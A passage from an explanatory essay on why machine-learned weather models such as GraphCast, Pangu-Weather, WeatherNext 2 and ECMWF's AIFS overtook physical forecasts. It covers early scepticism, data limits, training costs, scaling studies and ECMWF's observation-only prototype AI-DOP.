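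For heat, Wessel and colleagues found the opposite. They compared ECMWF's 2022 ensemble with two probabilistic networks from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. They judged the forecast probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. At three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24 percent better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent better. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen.

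Some of this gap came from errors that a weather service can correct. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, the corrected ensemble missed no more records than the networks. But it forecast records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14 percent.

The results depended more on which dataset was treated as the truth than they do for ordinary weather. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the HRES starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The networks clearly did better when judged against the HRES states, while the results against ERA5 were mixed. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the networks' Brier scores for records were 7 to 19 percent better than those of ECMWF's ensemble at three to three and a half days. The study shows that learning from past weather need not make forecasts of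 record heat worse than ECMWF's, but it covers only one year and one variable, and it does not rule out that the networks could fail on heat far beyond their training data.

Winds in tropical cyclones remain harder to forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78 percent. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But both networks underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 percent.

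Both networks were trained to represent a range of outcomes, so their weak winds cannot be due only to a loss that rewards averaging. Google had fine-tuned them on HRES states, which contain stronger cyclones than ERA5, but the distribution of storm strengths in their forecasts remained close to that of ERA5. The coarse training data therefore probably contribute to the weak winds in tropical cyclones, even though they could not explain those in Storm Ciarán.

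## Why the jump came so fast

Several experts had doubted that learned forecasts would ever catch up with ECMWF's. In September 2019 specialists in weather, climate and computing met in Oxford to discuss using neural networks for prediction. Chantry, Christensen and colleagues introduced the workshop's papers in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*. They called the complete replacement of physical models "Hard AI" and found it "difficult to envisage" that this approach would outperform physical models at medium range. Early networks lost skill after a few days, nothing made them conserve mass or energy, and good observations covered only about 10,000 days. They expected easier gains from "Soft AI", which replaces single components of a physical model with faster networks. The workshop reached no consensus. Participants who worked on high-performance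 computing were more hopeful because they expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a jump in computing power.

Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist who co-wrote that introduction, took a firmer view in *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020). He thought it "extremely unlikely" that AI would replace physical models at medium range, and did not believe it would ever "compete seriously" with them at seven to ten days. He wanted weather services to build global ensembles with a grid of 1 to 3 km and use neural networks to add local detail to the output. Rasp and Thuerey cited his essay as theoretical support for their view that there was too little data for machine learning to challenge physical models with a 10 km grid.

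In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) asked more broadly whether neural networks could replace the entire chain from raw observations to forecast. They thought this "not inconceivable", but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". They expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks. They also criticised sceptics who had tried very simple networks and then dismissed more powerful ones.

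In June 2023 Chantry and colleagues, writing for ECMWF, recalled the centre's earlier view that learned forecasting was an interesting research problem but "not a wise investment of ECMWF resources". At the time, the best networks matched an IFS run with a grid of about 200 km. Chantry and colleagues say the situation changed in the fourteen months between February 2022 and April 2023.

### Why forty years of weather seemed too short

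The doubts came mainly from a shortage of data. ERA5's 350,000 hourly states might contain only about 15,000 independent ones, and large networks had already begun to overfit. Rasp and Thuerey tested this by training networks with 16, 32, 64 or 128 filters in each layer to forecast three days ahead. Each doubling of the filters roughly quadrupled the parameters. The larger networks were more accurate, but the gains shrank and the gap between training and test errors widened. Rasp and Thuerey concluded that the amount of training data probably limits how skilful a network can become.

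The reason they suggested can be put in a formula. Suppose that a network has $n$ training examples of similar starting states, and that the outcomes scatter around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical error in its estimate of that average is

$$\text{error}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

If temperatures scatter by 0.3 K after six hours and by 3 K after five days, a network that forecasts five days ahead needs 100 times as many examples as one that forecasts six hours ahead to estimate the average temperature equally well.

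Palmer described the problem in terms of analogues, past days that closely resemble today. A forecaster who finds one can look up what happened next, but Palmer cited an estimate that finding two states of the northern hemisphere that agree to within observational error would take about $10^{30}$ years of records.

Palmer also argued that small details often decide a forecast. Meteorologists can calculate which changes to a starting state would most improve a particular forecast. These are mostly changes to features that start out smaller than an ordinary weather system and then grow into large ones. The features account for so little of the atmosphere's total variation that he expected a network with a limited training record to miss them.

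Rasp and Thuerey also had a result that counted against their forecast of a ceiling. When they trained the same network on grids of 22.5, 11.25 and 5.625 degrees, the errors fell with each refinement. They could not tell whether this would continue on finer grids, which were too technically demanding for their study. They also noted that in other fields very large networks sometimes improve again despite overfitting. So they had extrapolated their forecast from small networks on coarse grids, as they partly acknowledged.

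### Where the argument went wrong

A forecast can draw on past days that match today in only some places. Suppose a hemisphere has 30 regions, and each has one of ten types of weather, independently of the rest. There are $10^{30}$ possible maps, so nobody will ever see the same one twice. Now suppose that a region's weather tomorrow depends only on its own weather today and that of two neighbours, by a rule that is the same everywhere. Then there are only 1,000 situations to learn, and each day supplies 30 examples, or almost 11,000 a year.

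The real atmosphere behaves differently depending on latitude, terrain and season, so developers give the networks this information as inputs. But a network can interpolate between similar situations, so it doesn't need an exact match in its training data, even for local conditions.

The number of values that a network must predict in training gives some idea of the change between 2020 and 2022. The figures for Rasp and Thuerey's residual network assume three output fields and the 5 million parameters that Keisler attributed to it.

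| | Residual network, 2020 | Keisler's graph network, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Target values per state | 6,144 | about 5.1 million |
| Training states | about 324,000 | about 105,000 |
| Total target values | 2 billion | 535 billion |
| Parameters | about 5 million | 6.7 million |
| Target values per parameter | about 400 | about 80,000 |

Keisler trained on a third as many states, so the whole increase came from including more values in each state. The gain in information was smaller than the 200-fold increase in the table, because temperatures at neighbouring grid points or heights are usually almost the same. Halving the grid spacing of a smooth map quadruples the number of values but adds very little new information.

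A more cautious count includes only places at least 1,000 km apart. The Earth's surface has room for about 500 of them, so 15,000 independent days contain about 7.5 million local examples. That number is also rough, since weather in distant places is sometimes linked. But if a network can use the same rule in many places, counting whole maps understated the data by a large factor.

Networks had been able to apply one rule across the whole globe since 2018. Dueben and Bauer's local network did this, and so did the convolutional filters of Rasp and Thuerey. But Rasp and Thuerey forecast three or five days ahead in a single pass. Over that time, the weather at one place depends on conditions thousands of kilometres away, and a hemisphere holds few separate areas that large, so it provides few training examples. Similar starting conditions also lead to more varied outcomes, so a network learns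 less from each example. A model that steps forward six hours at a time avoids both problems.

Short steps were not enough by themselves either. The 2020 network of Weyn and colleagues combined shared filters with six-hour steps, but Rasp and Thuerey's was more accurate. Weyn's network carried only four fields from one step to the next, and none of them was humidity or wind. A local rule can work only if the local state contains most of what determines the next state. Lessig (2024) likewise said in *Machine learning for weather prediction*, a lecture for ECMWF, that skilful medium-range forecasts need a fairly complete description of the atmosphere. Keisler was the first to combine such a description with shared filters and short steps on a global scale, and found no overfitting.

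The exact step length mattered less. Keisler's model did worse with a three-hour step than with a six-hour one, and much of Pangu-Weather's accuracy came from using a 24-hour step. A day is apparently still short enough for a model to learn from forty years of data how the atmosphere changes over that time.

Palmer's argument about small features fits the networks quite well, although the prediction he based on it failed. The networks lose fine detail, and tiny errors in the starting state grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network. Yet the same network's Z500 forecasts stayed useful for more than nine days. To forecast large weather patterns, it seems to be enough to learn how small features affect them on average.

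Beating HRES at day 8 would also have proved little by Palmer's own standard, because he considered single forecasts of a chaotic system unscientific, including those from HRES. He cared about reliable probabilities for extreme events. Stronger evidence comes from learned ensembles that have since given better probabilities than ECMWF's physical ensemble, for instance for record heat. But the clearest of those results are for forecasts about three days ahead, and Palmer had singled out days 7 to 10.

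### Memory and money

The early networks were small partly because the hardware had limited memory. Rasp and Thuerey trained each of theirs in about a day on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes. Weyn and colleagues used a processor with 16 or 32 gigabytes, and Keisler used one with 40. In Keisler's network, storing 256 numbers for each of the 65,160 grid points takes 67 megabytes in total, and training on a 12-step rollout produces many such sets of numbers. In 2020, Rasp and colleagues had already predicted that memory would quickly become the limit for competitive models, which might have to train on several processors at once.

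A better network design could partly make up for limited memory. One of FourCastNet's 0.25-degree training examples would just have fitted on Rasp and Thuerey's 11-gigabyte card, but their own network would have needed several times as much memory at that resolution.

The budgets for the final training runs differed enormously.

| Model | Processors | Training time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
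| Residual network, 2020 | 1 GTX 2080 | about 1 day per network | 1 |
| Keisler's graph network | 1 A100 | 5.5 days | 5.5 |
| FourCastNet | 64 A100 | about 16 hours | 43 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | about 4 weeks | about 900 |
| Pangu-Weather, four networks | 192 V100 | about 16 days per network | about 12,300 |

Keisler's run cost about $370 on Google's cloud service. At the same price per processor-day, GraphCast's would have cost roughly $60,000 and Pangu-Weather's roughly $830,000. These conversions are crude because the processors differ in speed and price. The table also leaves out the experiments that came before the final runs.

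For $370, one researcher produced forecasts that generally beat those of the US weather service's global model on standard scores, at least when they started from ERA5. A lack of money therefore can't have held the field back before 2022. Developers spent far more to beat HRES, perhaps more than they needed to. The light version of Pangu-Weather came close to the IFS at day 5 with less than 1 percent of the full model's computation.

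Keisler did depend on recent hardware. The 40-gigabyte processor, together with software that discarded and recomputed intermediate results, let him train a larger model on a denser grid. Cheap training on new processors is consistent with the optimists' argument at the Oxford workshop that chips built for deep learning would change what was feasible.

### Borrowed designs, free data and new competitors

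The developers took most of their designs from other fields, so they didn't have to wait for a theory of how a network should represent weather. Keisler adapted a method for simulating physical systems, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather were based on networks for images, and the FengWu team borrowed its replay buffer from reinforcement learning.

The ERA5 reanalysis was also ready to use. Keisler downloaded 2.1 terabytes of training data from a public server, and the other teams used the same record. In 2018 Dueben and Bauer had trained on less than eight years of ERA5. Without it, each team would have needed its own reanalysis, which only a few institutions can produce.

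The contribution of the shared benchmark, WeatherBench, is harder to establish. Schultz and colleagues thought that public test sets had driven progress in image and speech recognition, and complained in 2021 that meteorology had almost none apart from WeatherBench. Chantry and colleagues credited it with opening the problem to researchers from many backgrounds. Keisler took earlier networks' scores from the WeatherBench website and tried to copy its test procedure. But the main models of 2022 and 2023 needed finer data than WeatherBench supplied, so their developers went directly to ERA5. The benchmark still gave those developers a target and rival models to beat, which may have mattered a good deal, though nobody has measured the effect.

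Most of the later models came from technology companies, including NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind. These companies had the processors and the machine-learning staff, and no physical forecasting system to maintain. ECMWF had the data and the meteorologists but had decided against the investment. The companies' entry probably explains why HRES lost its lead in late 2022 rather than some years later. It does not explain the first leap, which Keisler made alone in the same month that NVIDIA's researchers and their partners released FourCastNet.

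ECMWF caught up quickly once it changed its mind about learned models. Lessig dates the first prototype of its own, AIFS, to October 2023, four months after Chantry and colleagues wrote about the other models' success. By then the methods and several trained networks were public. A newcomer could catch up in months, which suggests that the most important knowledge was easy to pass on.

### Architecture, training and data

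The jump probably didn't depend on any one architecture, since by 2024, according to Lessig, a range of architectures achieved similar scores. Each of the three stages of a typical model (encoder, processor and decoder) could be a graph network or a transformer, among other options.

In controlled experiments, the choice of architecture mostly made little difference to accuracy. To and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's special position biases did not change the lowest error reached, and three of the four designs that Bonev and colleagues compared scored almost the same. But GraphCast got worse without its long edges, and plain Fourier networks did worse than several other types in a comparison on real weather data. Architecture seems to have mattered most as a way to spread information across a fine grid without using too much memory, which several designs could do.

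Choices in training often made a larger difference. Keisler ranked error rescaling among the most important decisions, and FengWu's forecasts deteriorated much faster without the replay buffer. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) attributes the new version's clearly greater skill over the previous one to more training data and better fine-tuning on rollouts. The developers also set a minimum weight for stratospheric errors in training, and forecasts at 100 and 50 hPa improved significantly. GraphCast had lost to HRES at those levels, where its own training weights were low, so a similar change might have recovered some of its losses. In the medium range, the new AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in forecast skill.

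Scaling studies approach the question more systematically. A scaling law, as *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) explains, relates a network's error to its size $N$, the amount of training data $D$ and the computation $C$. The relation is often close to a power law, for example

$$L\approx a\,D^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error on data kept out of training, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to experiments. With a fixed budget, a larger network can process fewer examples, so researchers look for the best division between the two. In language models, early work favoured large networks and less data, and a later study found that much more data per parameter was better.

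Weather researchers took up this question late. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not identified the best combination of network size and data for each compute budget. Without that information, it is hard to tell a real scaling law from a side effect of a particular architecture or dataset. For instance, larger networks may do better only because the smaller ones were not trained for long enough.

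Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several weather networks in this way in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* and found that, for a fixed amount of computation, more training data helped more than a larger network. Data had the strongest effect on Aurora, Microsoft's model, whose error fell by a factor of up to 3.2 with ten times the data. In the formula above that corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.5$, so each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 30 percent. GraphCast used its parameters most efficiently but used its hardware poorly. Unlike language models, all the networks gained more from wider layers, with more numbers in each, than from extra layers.

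The sceptics of 2020 were right that data limited the networks, and it still does, but they misjudged how much skill the existing record could support. The studies are limited evidence about 2022, because they examine later networks and judge them by the error on held-out data, which does not necessarily reflect the quality of a ten-day forecast or of a warning. They also cannot show how much a benchmark or a company's decision to enter the field contributed.

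The evidence suggests that the main causes were dense, complete training data and the methods of training, which larger memory allowed developers to use. The choice of architecture seems to have mattered less. Most of the ingredients existed by 2020, but hardly anyone had combined them at sufficient scale. Once Keisler and the FourCastNet team had shown that the combination worked, others could improve several parts at once, which made progress look more sudden than the advances behind it.

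### What the networks inherited from physics

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had no conservation laws built in, although Schultz and colleagues had expected physical constraints to be decisive. Keisler was somewhat surprised that forecasts remained stable for six days without any. Much of the physics came from the training data. In ERA5, the IFS fills the gaps between observations with states that largely obey its equations, so every training example shows winds, pressures and temperatures that are consistent with one another. Schultz and colleagues had noted that a network's forecasts would be only as consistent as its data unless developers added constraints.

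The networks thus learned from what Lessig calls an optimal blend of observations and physical models. Data assimilation, developed over decades, had already dealt with faulty thermometers, satellites that measure radiation instead of temperature, and oceans without weather balloons. The models of 2022 and 2023 also depended on it for every new forecast, because they started from an analysis. Rasp and Thuerey had pointed this out in 2020 as a reason why even a perfect learned model would not make the physical ones redundant.

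The fast progress was in one part of forecasting, the step from one complete state of the atmosphere to the next. Comparing two years of network development with decades of numerical weather prediction leaves out that the networks started from what those decades had produced.

ECMWF is producing an improved successor to ERA5. According to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), it will cover more than 75 years, and the first part, from 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027. Developers who train on ERA6 will still depend on the physical model used to produce it.

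### Forecasting straight from observations

ECMWF is also testing whether a network can forecast without the analysis. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), a version of AIFS that trains only on observations, without ERA5, and doesn't need an IFS analysis to start a forecast.

AI-DOP estimates the current state of the atmosphere from the latest 30 hours of observations, which it processes in five six-hour windows. An encoder turns the observations into an internal description, a processor moves this description forward in time, and a decoder predicts what instruments would measure later. The inputs include microwave and infrared satellite soundings, winds over the sea, and measurements from weather balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. These are only some of the observations the IFS uses, and ECMWF plans to add more types.

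ECMWF says AI-DOP produced skilful medium-range forecasts in experiments on past cases. The team then connected it to live data, which is a much harder test than a cleaned archive because observations arrive late, with gaps and errors. By November 2026 two versions were running every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. They can deliver a forecast within minutes of the latest observations. The data processing repeats every ten minutes, so hourly or half-hourly forecasts would be possible in principle.

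AI-DOP is still a prototype, and the IFS and AIFS remain ECMWF's operational systems. The prototype also relies on the centre's existing software for collecting and preparing observations, which 4D-Var uses too. But it removes the two largest dependencies on physical modelling, the training record and the starting state. This goes some way towards the end-to-end system that Schultz and colleagues thought would need fundamental breakthroughs.

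*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares a network that forecasts clouds from satellite observations alone with one that also receives ERA5 fields. The second was significantly more accurate at every lead time, which suggests that a reanalysis still contains information that networks fail to extract from observations alone. The second network also beat a physical model for about the first six hours, then fell behind it. Forecasting clouds a few hours ahead is a different task from AI-DOP's, so the result is only indirect evidence about medium-range forecasting. But it fits the view that networks benefit greatly from complete grids of wind, humidity and temperature, which the satellite does not measure directly.

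### A task unusually open to fast progress

Forecasting the upper-air fields had several properties that rarely occur together. Each state in ERA5 serves as the correct forecast from the state before it, so nobody had to label data by hand. The atmosphere follows much the same rules everywhere, and over a few hours chance has little effect. A developer could test a new network on a past year in an afternoon, whereas a doctor testing a new treatment has to wait for patients to recover. Palmer counted the falsifiability of its predictions among meteorology's great strengths. HRES gave developers a strong baseline with published scores.

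The networks were also trained to minimise nearly the same quantity as the standard score, the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Chantry and colleagues wrote that "scores can be optimised", and machine-learning models are built to do that. Improvements in RMSE were therefore quick and easy to demonstrate, including some that came from smoother maps.

Progress was slower where one of these properties was missing. ERA5 was a poor training target for rainfall and the strongest cyclones. Extremes are also scarce, and Schultz and colleagues noted that a place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes of rain above 25 mm an hour in a decade. Pooling examples from many places helps, as Sun and colleagues found for strong cyclones, but only if the other places have storms of the same kind.
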